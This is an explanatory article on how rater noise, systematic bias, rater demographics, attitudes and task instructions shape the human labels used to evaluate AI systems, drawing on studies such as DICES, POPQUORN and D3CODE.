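# Rater bias and the number of raters per item in AI evaluation data

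## How are human labels used to evaluate AI, and how can they go wrong?

Human labels are people's judgements about a text, an image or the output of an AI system. A person might label a comment as toxic, a chatbot's reply as unsafe, or one of two answers as better. AI developers use these labels both to train models and to evaluate them. In evaluation, the labels serve as the standard of correctness, so errors in them lead to errors in the score.

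Much current AI evaluation relies on human labels, including safety ratings, preference votes and expert grades. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations on 16 dimensions of safety. On LMArena, a public website, users see replies from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank models on a public leaderboard. In medicine and other specialised fields, experts grade AI output much as they would grade a trainee's work.

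### From a chatbot reply to a score

Suppose a company has built a filter to catch unsafe chatbot replies and wants to know how well it works. It gathers a thousand replies. In one, the chatbot tells a user who asked about taking a second sleeping tablet that one extra is usually fine, but that they should check the leaflet. This reply is an item, meaning one thing to be judged.

The company writes instructions that define "unsafe" and give a few examples. It then hires raters, whom many papers call annotators, to give the labels. The raters come from a rater pool, which might be everyone on a crowdsourcing site who lives in the United States and speaks English as a first language. Five raters see the reply about the tablets, and each marks it safe or unsafe. The number of labels per item is the label redundancy, usually written K, and here K is 5. For N items, the company pays for N × K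 labels, here 5,000. This total is its annotation budget.

Next the company combines the five labels by majority vote, and the winning answer becomes the item's gold label, the single answer that counts as correct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, note that researchers often reserve "gold" for expert labels and call a majority answer "silver", but both are used the same way in evaluation. The filter then classifies each of the thousand replies, and its accuracy is the share of its classifications that match the gold labels. If another filter matches more of them, it is considered better. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, treat this comparison of two models against one set of gold labels as the basic act of evaluation.

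The majority vote is where information first drops out. Take two replies from the thousand:

| | Labels from five raters | Share "unsafe" | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 5 unsafe, 0 safe | 100% | unsafe |
| Reply 2 | 3 unsafe, 2 safe | 60% | unsafe |

A filter that passes Reply 2 as safe is penalized as much as one that passes Reply 1, although two in five people would agree that Reply 2 is safe. The gold label of Reply 2 is also much more likely to change if a new panel rates it. If 60% of the whole pool would call the reply unsafe, a new panel of five returns a majority for "unsafe" only about 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, the gold label flips, and so does every model's score on that item. For a reply that 95% of the pool would call unsafe, the chance of a flip is about one in a thousand.

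The majority is also not always right. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of work on rater disagreement, point out that experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks. If one of the five raters is a pharmacist, her vote on the tablets counts the same as anyone else's. An obvious precaution is to store and publish each rater's own label, known as disaggregated labels, alongside or instead of the combined one. This preserves information that can't be recovered from the majority label, and anyone can still compute a majority later.

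### What a rating is made of

To see why five people give different answers, it helps to put the judgement on a scale, say from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous), and to treat each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = the item's average level + the rater's severity + the rater's particular reaction to that item + momentary error

The average level is what the reply would get if everyone in the pool rated it many times. Severity is a rater's tendency to mark higher or lower than others across all items. The third part is specific to one rater and one item, and the fourth is whatever would change if the same rater rated the same item again. Suppose the tablet reply has an average level of 3.0. One rater is generally strict (+0.7), once worked in a pharmacy and takes advice about doses especially seriously (+0.8), and is half watching television (−0.5), so she gives it a 4.0.

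When the label is yes or no, the sum affects the probability that the rater picks "unsafe". A rater's strictness therefore makes a large difference to the label when a reply is borderline, but almost none when a reply gives instructions for poisoning someone.

The closest published version of this model is in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), which adapts it from survey research and psychological testing. The paper illustrates the parts with remarks that two people judge for offensiveness on two occasions. One person rates "You're being ridiculous" offensive both times and the other rates it inoffensive both times, because they read the item differently. Both people regard sarcasm as offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss", which is a stable tendency of that rater. One rater mislabels "That's the dumbest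 thing I've ever heard" by mistake on the first occasion and corrects herself on the second. The paper's version also has a fifth part, for items so ambiguous that nobody can settle on a reading, such as "Oh, that's just perfect" with no context.

How much errors vary between items and between raters depends partly on what counts as the right answer. Chew and colleagues fitted their model to 500 pairs of sentences on which four people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, errors varied much more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between raters (0.30). Two months later, the same four people had reviewed the labels without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted as errors only labels later rejected by the rater who had given them, the standard deviation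 fell to 0.05 between items and rose to 1.19 between raters. Four people are too few to show reliably how much people in general differ, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the reversal is harder to dismiss.

In some evaluations, differences between raters are the largest source of variation in scores. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, audited their own benchmark, in which three fluent Bangla speakers scored how well emojis from eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The raters' average scores on the five-point scale were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, so the harshest and most lenient raters differed by about 1.5 points. Of the random variation in the scores, 29.1% came from who the rater was, 22.9% from particular raters' reactions to particular sentences, and only 7.3% from the sentences themselves. Another 32.6% was a mix of momentary error and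 raters' reactions to individual outputs, which the study could not separate because each rater scored each output only once.

Separating out momentary error requires having the same people label the same items again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked 16 raters to label 200 short texts for four different tasks, then repeat the labeling two weeks later. On average, raters repeated their own earlier label 74% of the time, not much more often than two different raters agreed with each other (67%). The study was small and deliberately used texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary items. Still, on difficult items, a fair part of the apparent disagreement between people also occurs when one person labels the same item twice.

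### Noise, systematic bias and honest disagreement

The four parts make it possible to keep three problems separate that all show up as "wrong" labels.

Noise is variation that averages out as more independent ratings are collected. Momentary error is noise in any evaluation. For example, a tired rater might mark the tablet reply "safe" but would have marked it "unsafe" after lunch. Differences in rater severity are also noise if each item gets a fresh draw of raters, because harsh and mild raters offset each other over enough draws. A later section gives the formulas for how fast this happens.

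If the same few people rate every item, rating more items does not average out their harshness or leniency. This does less harm when every rater scores every model, because a harsh rater is then harsh to all of them. In the emoji benchmark, the harm came from raters favouring different models. One rater gave about a third of a point more for every extra emoji, while another showed no significant preference for length. Sadab and Sakhawat found that removing one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three possible cases. One model came first with one pair of raters and last with another.

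Systematic bias is a shift that the whole pool shares, so adding raters from the same pool cannot remove it. Suppose the instructions are vague and all five raters take "unsafe" to mean rude or obscene. The reply about the tablets is courteous, so all five mark it safe. Fifty more raters with the same instructions would do the same, and the unanimous result would look like excellent data. Harvey and colleagues base their main argument on the possibility that raters agree because they have misunderstood the concept in the same way. Agreement therefore does not prove that the labels measure what the researchers wanted. A pool can also be biased because it leaves out groups of people who would have read the items differently.

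A pool of raters is biased when its average severity, or its average reaction to certain items, differs from that of the people whose judgement the evaluation is supposed to represent. Detecting this bias requires comparing the labels with something outside the pool.

Honest disagreement occurs when careful raters understand the task and still differ. One nurse may believe that a chatbot should never comment on doses, while another thinks accurate general information is safer than a refusal that leaves the user guessing. Each would probably give the same answer a month later. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes a real case, in which three experts rated AI replies to mental-health questions. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. The experts agreed least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers,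 and their disagreement was systematic because they held different views of what an AI system should take on. The average of their scores may well describe a position that none of them holds.

Whether a disagreement between raters counts as noise depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If the company only wants the average opinion of nurses, its choice of nurse introduces random error, which hiring more nurses reduces. If it wants to know how many nurses would object to the reply, the difference between the two nurses is what it is trying to measure, and a majority vote discards it. Momentary error is not useful for either purpose.

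### Where three to five labels came from

According to Korn and Welty, most researchers settle for one to five raters per item. Pandita and colleagues trace the usual figure of three to five to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), and say that it comes from the literature on machine learning rather than on its evaluation.

Expert labels for language data were slow and expensive to collect, so Snow and colleagues tested whether untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, could supply labels of similar quality. They collected ten labels per item on five tasks. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers averaged the scores of two workers, then three, and so on up to ten, to find how many workers it took for the average to track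 the experts' scores as well as a single expert did. Overall it took four, but the number varied widely by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell short of one expert.

Snow and colleagues (2008) also trained a simple program to recognise emotions in headlines. On five of the seven scales, a program trained on one worker label per headline did better on average than a program trained on one expert's labels. A few cheap labels were therefore good enough for training. But Snow and colleagues did not set a rule of three to five labels per item, and they did not examine how many labels it takes to tell two competing models apart.

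Label errors may matter more in evaluation than in training. A model in training sees thousands of examples, and random mistakes in their labels partly cancel. In a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with gold labels), each label counts as the truth when models are ranked. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) draws this contrast for pairs of nearly equivalent answers, which it describes as usable for training but poor as test items. Expert labels can also be wrong. In another of the 2008 tasks, on the meaning of the word "president", the workers voted nine to one against a gold label that had mistakenly classified the Egyptian president as the head of a company, so a model that answered correctly would have lost a point.

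Cost keeps the number of raters per item low. Snow and colleagues paid $25.82 for 21,690 labels, about a tenth of a cent each, so they could easily afford ten labels per item. Labels cost far more when a clinician has to read a long consultation before grading it. Whatever the price per label, going from five raters per item to twenty quadruples the cost, so a team with a fixed budget would have to cut a thousand items to 250. Adding raters also doesn't increase the number of items, which is usually what impresses people in a headline description of a dataset.

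A few raters are sometimes enough. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters graded consultations with simulated patients, some by an AI system and some by human audiologists. Single-rater agreement was only moderate, and the AI's average lead ranged from 0.64 points with one rater to 2.34 with another. Yet all four raters put the AI ahead, it scored higher in 107 of 115 direct comparisons, and dropping any one rater left the order unchanged. The gap between the AI and the audiologists was large compared with the differences between raters, whereas in the emoji benchmark barely a third of a point separated the best model from the worst. A team has to choose N and K before it collects any labels, when it can only guess how large the gap between systems will be compared with the differences between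 raters.

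## Do raters from different social groups give different labels?

The three raters of the emoji benchmark differed by up to 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Three people are too few to show whether such differences are purely personal or related to characteristics such as age, gender, race and country. If labels do differ between social groups, a company that hires mostly from one group gets mostly that group's labels, and hiring more people from the same group will not correct this. From 2021 onwards, several research teams built datasets to test whether social groups label differently. They collected more labels than usual, kept each rater's individual label, and recorded which groups the raters belonged to.

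### Toxic comments

The study with the most raters, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), had 17,280 people in the United States rate the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Raters worked through batches of 20 comments, and five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The researchers then estimated how much each rater trait changed the odds of a rating of "moderately toxic" or worse, holding the other traits constant.

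The odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for raters who identified as LGBTQ+ as for other raters, but only 1.13 times as high for members of racial or ethnic minorities. Odds ratios look larger than the changes in percentage they represent. If a rater has a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater has a chance of about 41%, and an otherwise similar rater from a racial or ethnic minority about 33%.

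Raters' experiences and beliefs predicted their labels better than race did. Raters who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, and those for whom religion was very important had 1.84 times the odds of those for whom it was not. Raters who had seen toxic content online had lower odds (0.78 times), perhaps because they had seen worse. Raters answered the questions about experience after they had finished rating, so the comments they had just read may have influenced their answers.

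In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) set up three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group who were neither. Five raters from each pool labelled each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African Americans, and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

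On average, the rater pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, a tiny gap that reached statistical significance because the dataset is so large. The control pool's odds were 0.986 times those of the African American pool, which was not a significant difference. The gaps were wider for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool. The control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to label a comment an insult.

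The pools differed more on some single comments than their overall averages suggest. On about one comment in eight, an identity pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These gaps went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall averages. Of the comments with such gaps, 71% mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched exactly. The groups therefore seem to differ less in how severely they rate overall than in how they react to particular comments, especially comments about themselves. One in eight overstates the effect of identity, though, because two panels of five raters from the same pool would also differ by a full point on some comments. On the other hand, the recruiting firm picked the people who did best on a screening quiz with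 fixed answers, which may have made the pools more alike than the groups they came from.

### Unsafe chatbots

Chatbot safety is a broader judgement than toxicity. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings for two sets of deliberately hard conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the first set, 173 raters in the United States and India supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. In the second, 123 raters, all in the United States, each rated all 350 conversations. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, the second set still had 21 to 25 raters in each of four racial groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). Because these raters all saw the same conversations, a difference between groups cannot come from one group having been given worse material.

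Black and White raters differed widely on one conversation in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023). A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it is not typical. The groups are also small, which makes the 34-point gap uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 7 to 61 points.

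Homan and colleagues fitted a Bayesian multilevel model to the labels of 252 raters on all 1,340 conversations in the dataset. The model accounts for the average level of each conversation and the severity of each rater, then adds shifts for the rater's race, gender, age and education. It also allows the effect of race to depend on the other traits, since a difference between two racial groups may exist only among women, for example.

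Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two did. Among Asian raters, women reported fewer unsafe conversations than men, while among White and South Asian raters, women reported more. In the model, East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but this estimate rests on very few people because the pool had only 24 East Asian raters, men included. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but contradicts itself about the direction. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

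The model's group terms explained 28 to 30% of the variance. These terms include the phase of data collection as well as demographics, and phase had the largest effect. The third phase used different conversations and recruited only in the United States, so the figure doesn't show how much of the variance demographics explain.

The DICES labels also show a clearer gap, between the crowd and the company's own safety experts. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. This suggests that a rater's job can matter as much as demographic traits.

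### A representative sample and 21 countries

Most crowdsourced rater pools do not match the demographics of their country, but Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited 1,484 people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 labels from four tasks. In one task, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Compared with White raters, Black raters scored the same comment about 0.29 points higher, and Hispanic or Latino raters scored it about 0.30 points lower. Education made no significant difference.

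The statistical model behind all of these figures allowed for differences between comments but not between individual raters. Each rater scored 50 comments, so the model treated one harsh rater's 50 labels as 50 independent pieces of evidence. As a result, the reported margins of error are too narrow, and one unusual rater can shift a small group's average. The gap between Black and White raters may well be real, but it is less certain than the significance tests suggest.

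Another of Pei and Jurgens's results calls for similar caution. They compared each group's average scores with the scores that earlier raters had given the same comments. White raters' averages correlated with the old scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' averages at only about 0.4. They infer that the earlier raters were probably mostly White, but part of this gap would appear whoever the earlier raters were. Each comment had about nine labels, and in a representative American sample perhaps one of the nine comes from a Black rater and six from White raters. An average of one label is much noisier than an average of six, and noisier averages correlate less well with other scores.

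POPQUORN also includes a task with right answers. When 459 people marked the answers to questions about short passages, accuracy varied with race, age and education, and people with graduate degrees did better than those who had stopped at high school. Pei and Jurgens connect this to unequal schooling in the United States. On this task, a gap between groups means that one group got more answers wrong, so it would be a mistake to preserve the gap as a difference of perspective.

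For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and had each person rate the offensiveness of 40 English comments. Each of the 4,554 comments received at least three labels from every region, or at least 24 in all. The labels varied substantially between regions, with significant differences for China, Brazil and Egypt, and the raters' moral values also shaped the variation.

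Some of the regional difference was in how often raters answered that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2 to 4% in the other regions. Raters elsewhere were probably more willing to guess or less willing to admit confusion, since it seems unlikely that Americans and Australians found English comments harder to read. Davani and colleagues dropped the "do not understand" answers before their main analysis, as most projects would, so the remaining labels had been selected differently in each region.

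The teams mostly chose items that people were likely to disagree about. Kumar and colleagues oversampled comments from the range where pilot raters had agreed least, Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments, and half of the D3CODE comments came from around the middle of an existing toxicity scale. This is sensible for studying disagreement, but the same groups would differ on far fewer labels in an ordinary stream of comments, most of which nobody objects to.

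### Where the results conflict

The American datasets do not agree on which traits matter:

| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | No significant difference | Ages 18–34 more likely to say "toxic" than ages 35–44 | Minorities slightly more likely to say "toxic" |
| Goyal and colleagues | Not compared | Not compared | No significant difference on toxicity between African American and control pools |
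| Homan and colleagues (also India) | Depends on race | Strong effect, direction unclear | No clear effect alone |
| Pei and Jurgens | No difference between men and women | Over-60s more offended than ages 18–25 | Black raters more offended than others |

Researchers have tested gender more often than any other trait but found the least evidence that it affects labels. Goyal and colleagues note that women gave lower toxicity ratings than men on average in an older set of Wikipedia comments. The newer studies in the table that compared men and women found no clear overall gap. Biester and colleagues (2022) looked for gender differences across several tasks and found very few that were significant, according to Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. According to Xu and Jurgens, the tasks with little sign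 of group differences include judging whether two words are similar, whether a text is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. These judgements have little to do with a rater's place in society, so the lack of differences is weak evidence about toxicity or safety ratings. It does suggest that a team labelling word similarity gains little from balancing its raters by gender.

The results for age are harder to reconcile. Younger adults were more likely to call comments toxic in one dataset, while older adults were more likely to find comments offensive in another. Kumar and colleagues suggest that young people know the sites' slang and are harassed more there, while Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people are less used to the tone of Reddit. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. Without a dataset that tests the two against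 each other, an adjustment for age that improves one project's labels could make another's worse.

### Members of the targeted group and outsiders

Comparing groups across all items may miss the most important differences if people react mainly to items about their own group. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) is designed around this possibility, with 6,822 posts that are each about one of eight groups, such as Muslims, women or Mexicans. The posts come from a collection of machine-written text, and for 4,302 of them a language model also wrote a surrounding conversation. The researchers hired 828 people in the United States and collected six labels per post, three from members of the group and three from outsiders.

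Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Much of this disagreement could occur without any difference between the two populations, because panels of three are very small. If 30% of members and 30% of outsiders would call a certain post toxic, a panel of three from each group would still reach different majorities about a third of the time.

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, since disagreements due to chance alone would go in both directions equally often. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic. All raters judged whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted. Members could draw on their own reactions, but outsiders had to guess how members would react.

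In contrast, Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ raters are more likely to call comments toxic, but their raters judged comments from across social media and were not asked to speak for a particular group. Both patterns can also appear in the same dataset. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the LGBTQ pool was slightly more likely than the control pool to call comments toxic overall, but among the comments on which the two pools differed most, the control pool found 6.6% toxic and the LGBTQ pool 5.3%.

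Suvarna and colleagues argue that the members' labels should count as the gold labels. By that standard, existing tools for detecting toxic text were only 63.6% accurate on average. Noise in the three-person gold labels accounts for some of the errors, so the tools' true accuracy is probably higher. Even so, a tool trained on outsiders' labels will lose accuracy wherever the outsiders guessed wrong, and this loss would not appear on a benchmark that uses outsiders' labels as gold.

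### How much of the disagreement does demography explain?

Social groups can differ beyond doubt in how they label items, even when a rater's group is a poor predictor of that rater's labels. Kumar and colleagues adjusted a commercial toxicity classifier to fit its users. Setting a separate threshold for each demographic group improved its accuracy by 22%, while setting one for each individual improved it by 86%. This suggests that most of the disagreement came from differences between individuals rather than between demographic groups.

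Mohammadi and colleagues studied a dataset of 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had labelled as sexist or not. The raters' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together accounted for about 8% of the variation in the labels, far less than the content of the tweets did.

Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a group's average applies to an individual member. Black raters may find a comment more offensive on average, for example, but a particular Black rater may not. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much this fallacy matters for labelling. Using data from Kumar and colleagues, they trained a model to predict each rater's labels, with one part shared by all raters and another specific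 to the rater's group, such as people aged 25 to 34. For comparison, they trained one model without group information and another with raters assigned to groups at random. The model with real groups did not predict labels better than the one with random groups, and the researchers concluded that traits such as age do not explain how people label.

In 2025 the group published a follow-up using fine-tuned language models. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the studies in which demographic information had limited benefits or even did harm.

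Zhang and Çöltekin disagree with the 2023 conclusion. They argue that looking at one trait at a time is too crude, and that a combination of traits better reflects a person's actual social position. Using toxicity data from the same source, they gave models each rater's education, politics, age, gender, race, sexuality, income and religiosity together. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the "toxic" labels with fewer false alarms. The best model with these profiles scored 0.645, while a model that learned each rater's habits separately, with no profile, scored 0.543. The gap was similar on a second dataset, about hate speech (0.725 against 0.608).

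This is a real improvement in prediction, but it is weaker evidence about demography than it seems. The researchers separated the training and test data by text but not by rater, and in the hate-speech data nearly every rater appears in both. A profile of many traits fits so few people that it can almost identify an individual, so the model may have learned that a certain person is strict without learning anything about that person's social groups. The model without profiles was also at a disadvantage because it had to learn each rater's habits from a handful of labels, as Zhang and Çöltekin point out. Politics and religiosity are closer to attitudes than to demography. A fairer test would try the profiles on raters who are not in the training data.

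In October 2026, Wang and colleagues measured more directly how much of the variation in labels each demographic trait explains, in DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE. They looked only at variation among labels on the same item, so differences between mild and vile comments did not count. Any division of raters into groups, even a random one, explains a little of this variation by chance, so they corrected for this bias. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES.

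Two raters gave the same label to an item 63 to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. Whether they belonged to the same demographic group changed this rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

These figures cover one trait at a time. Combinations of traits, such as those in the DICES analysis, could explain more, but few datasets have enough people in each combination to tell. The 8% that Mohammadi and colleagues found for five traits together is not directly comparable, because it is a share of all the variation, including variation between tweets. Demography does not come close to explaining most of the disagreement in any of these datasets.

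### Why a small effect can still move an average

A trait that explains only 5% of the disagreement can still matter, as a small calculation shows.

Take a chatbot reply that 30% of a pool would call unsafe. Half the pool belongs to group A, in which 40% would call it unsafe, and half to group B, in which 20% would. Write 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". Each label is then a sum of three parts:

label = c + d + e

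Here c is the average for the whole pool (0.30), and d is the shift that members of a group share (+0.10 in group A and −0.10 in group B). The remainder, e, is everything particular to the rater and the moment, and it averages zero within each group.

Group membership explains about 5% of the variation in these labels. The variance of d is 0.01, the variance of the labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and 0.01 divided by 0.21 is 4.8%. The 20-point difference in opinion between the groups also has little effect on how often pairs of raters agree. Two people from the same group agree 60% of the time on average, and two people from different groups agree 56% of the time.

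Knowing a person's group does not help predict their label in this example. The best guess is "safe" for a member of either group, since 60% of group A and 80% of group B would choose it. That guess is right 70% of the time whether or not the group is known. A researcher who scored only individual predictions would conclude that the groups do not matter.

Suppose n people from group A label the reply and we average their labels. Each label contains the same c and d, so the average contains both in full. The remainders differ from person to person, some above zero and some below. If they are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance n × σ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. Adding more raters from group A therefore reduces the variance from individual differences but doesn't change the shared shift.

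For the difference between the two groups' averages on this reply, that gives:

| Raters per group | True gap | Typical random error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 63 points |
| 5 | 20 points | 28 points |
| 25 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 6 points |

The gap can't be detected with one rater from each group, but it is clear with a hundred. The calculation assumes that the differences between raters not explained by their group are independent, which fails if members of a group also share something else, such as an employer and training. The calculation also counts raters, not labels.

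Wang and colleagues use this argument to explain why earlier experiments conflicted. They had nine language models predict raters' labels, with and without a description of each rater. The description made almost no difference to predictions of individual labels. The models' balanced accuracy was 58.7% without it and at most 58.9% with it, where guessing scores 50%. But when the researchers compared the average prediction for each item with the share of raters who had found it offensive, adding the description reduced the squared error from 0.191 to about 0.13.

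Some of that improvement may come simply from the model varying its answers. A model that sees only the text will usually give the same answer for every rater, so its average for an item will usually be 0 or 1, while the true share is often somewhere between. A model that also sees descriptions of the raters varies its answers, which moves the average nearer the middle even if the model is wrong about how the groups differ. The 1/n arithmetic holds either way, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

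In an evaluation, the shared shift matters most for items near an even split. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would call another reply unsafe. Group membership explains just 4% of the variation in its labels, yet a panel of five raters from group A produces the gold label "unsafe" 68% of the time, and a panel of five from group B produces "safe" equally often. With 101 raters per panel, both figures rise to about 98%. The extra raters remove the noise but make the groups' opposite answers almost certain, so a filter that passes this reply would be correct by group B's gold label and wrong by group A's.

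Balancing the pool removes this bias if the evaluation is meant to represent both groups equally, but one rater's label still can't be taken as a group's view. D3CODE has about three raters per region for each comment, which is enough to compare regions over thousands of comments. On a single comment that 40% of a region's people would object to, the share of three raters who object is typically off by 28 points. With the 20-odd raters per racial group in DICES, the typical error is still around 10 points, so a group's view of a single conversation remains a rough estimate.

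## How do attitudes, stereotypes and instructions affect labels?

Demographic traits account for only a few percent of the disagreement between raters, so most of it must have other sources. Raters also bring assumptions about who wrote a text, the people it mentions, and what other people find offensive. The people who design the task add more assumptions through their instructions, examples and questions.

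To show that an assumption changes labels, researchers have to vary something themselves, ideally by randomly assigning raters to different versions of a task. Most studies of attitudes instead measure what raters already believe and check whether those beliefs correlate with their labels. The correlation can have another cause, such as a rater's politics, which may shape both the belief and the label.

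### What raters assume about the speaker

African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, includes words and endings that its speakers consider harmless but outsiders often find rude. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a toxicity detector made by Google's parent company. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, as 95% toxic.

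Sap and colleagues studied two widely used collections of labeled tweets. They found that the more a tweet resembled African American English, the more often raters had labeled it offensive in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and abusive in the second (0.35). They then trained a classifier on the first collection's labels. Among tweets that raters had not labeled offensive, it flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in English typical of White users.

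These correlations don't show that raters misjudged anything, because the tweets might have differed in content as well as dialect. The researchers therefore had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label 1,351 tweets in three versions of one task. In the first version, workers saw only the tweet. The second added the tweet's likely dialect, and the third added the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. A separate set of workers did each version and gave five labels per tweet. They answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For the tweets in African American English, the shares answering "yes" were:

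| Information shown with the tweet | Offensive to you | Offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All of these drops were statistically significant except the drop in personal offence with the dialect note. Since the tweets were the same in all three versions, their content cannot explain the differences.

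It is less clear what caused the drop. The notes also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and the sample answers in the race version marked several tweets by Black authors as not toxic. Workers may have followed these hints without changing their minds about the speaker. Sap and colleagues also do not report assigning workers to the versions at random. The 81 workers in the race version labelled an average of about 83 tweets each, so a few unusually lenient workers could account for part of the drop. Results for the other tweets would show whether these workers were more lenient in general, but the researchers published the comparison only for tweets in African American English.

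The experiment is still the most direct evidence that context about a speaker can change a label. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites it to argue that part of the bias against the dialect arises in labelling. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much of the change in labels came from beliefs and how much from instructions.

### What raters believe about racism and free speech

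Two raters who picture the same speaker may still disagree because they hold different views about racism or free speech. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts and then fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people but contained no slurs, five were harmless and written in African American English, and five contained swear words.

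Beliefs predicted ratings of the prejudiced posts well. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did those who thought that even offensive speech should be unrestricted (−0.47). Raters who believed that hate speech does harm found them more racist (0.53). Race was a much weaker predictor. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black raters gave the posts 3.85 on average and White raters 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. On a common measure, racist beliefs explained about 26% of the variation between raters in how offensive they found the prejudiced posts, and race explained about 1%.

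The 26% is not comparable with the small shares that demographic traits explained in datasets such as DICES. Those were shares of the variation in single labels, whereas each rater's score here is an average over five posts, which removes much of the momentary error. The belief scale also overlaps with the task, because it measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with a post like this will seldom call it racist, so the study partly measured the same opinion twice. The overlap makes little difference to a company choosing raters, because a pool with more people who hold that opinion will still return fewer "racist" labels.

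The results for African American English were much weaker. Raters with more racist beliefs found posts in the dialect slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09), and no belief predicted how offensive raters found them. Black and White raters did not differ significantly either. Later work, including *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, repeats the finding that people with racist beliefs are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic, usually without giving the size of the correlation.

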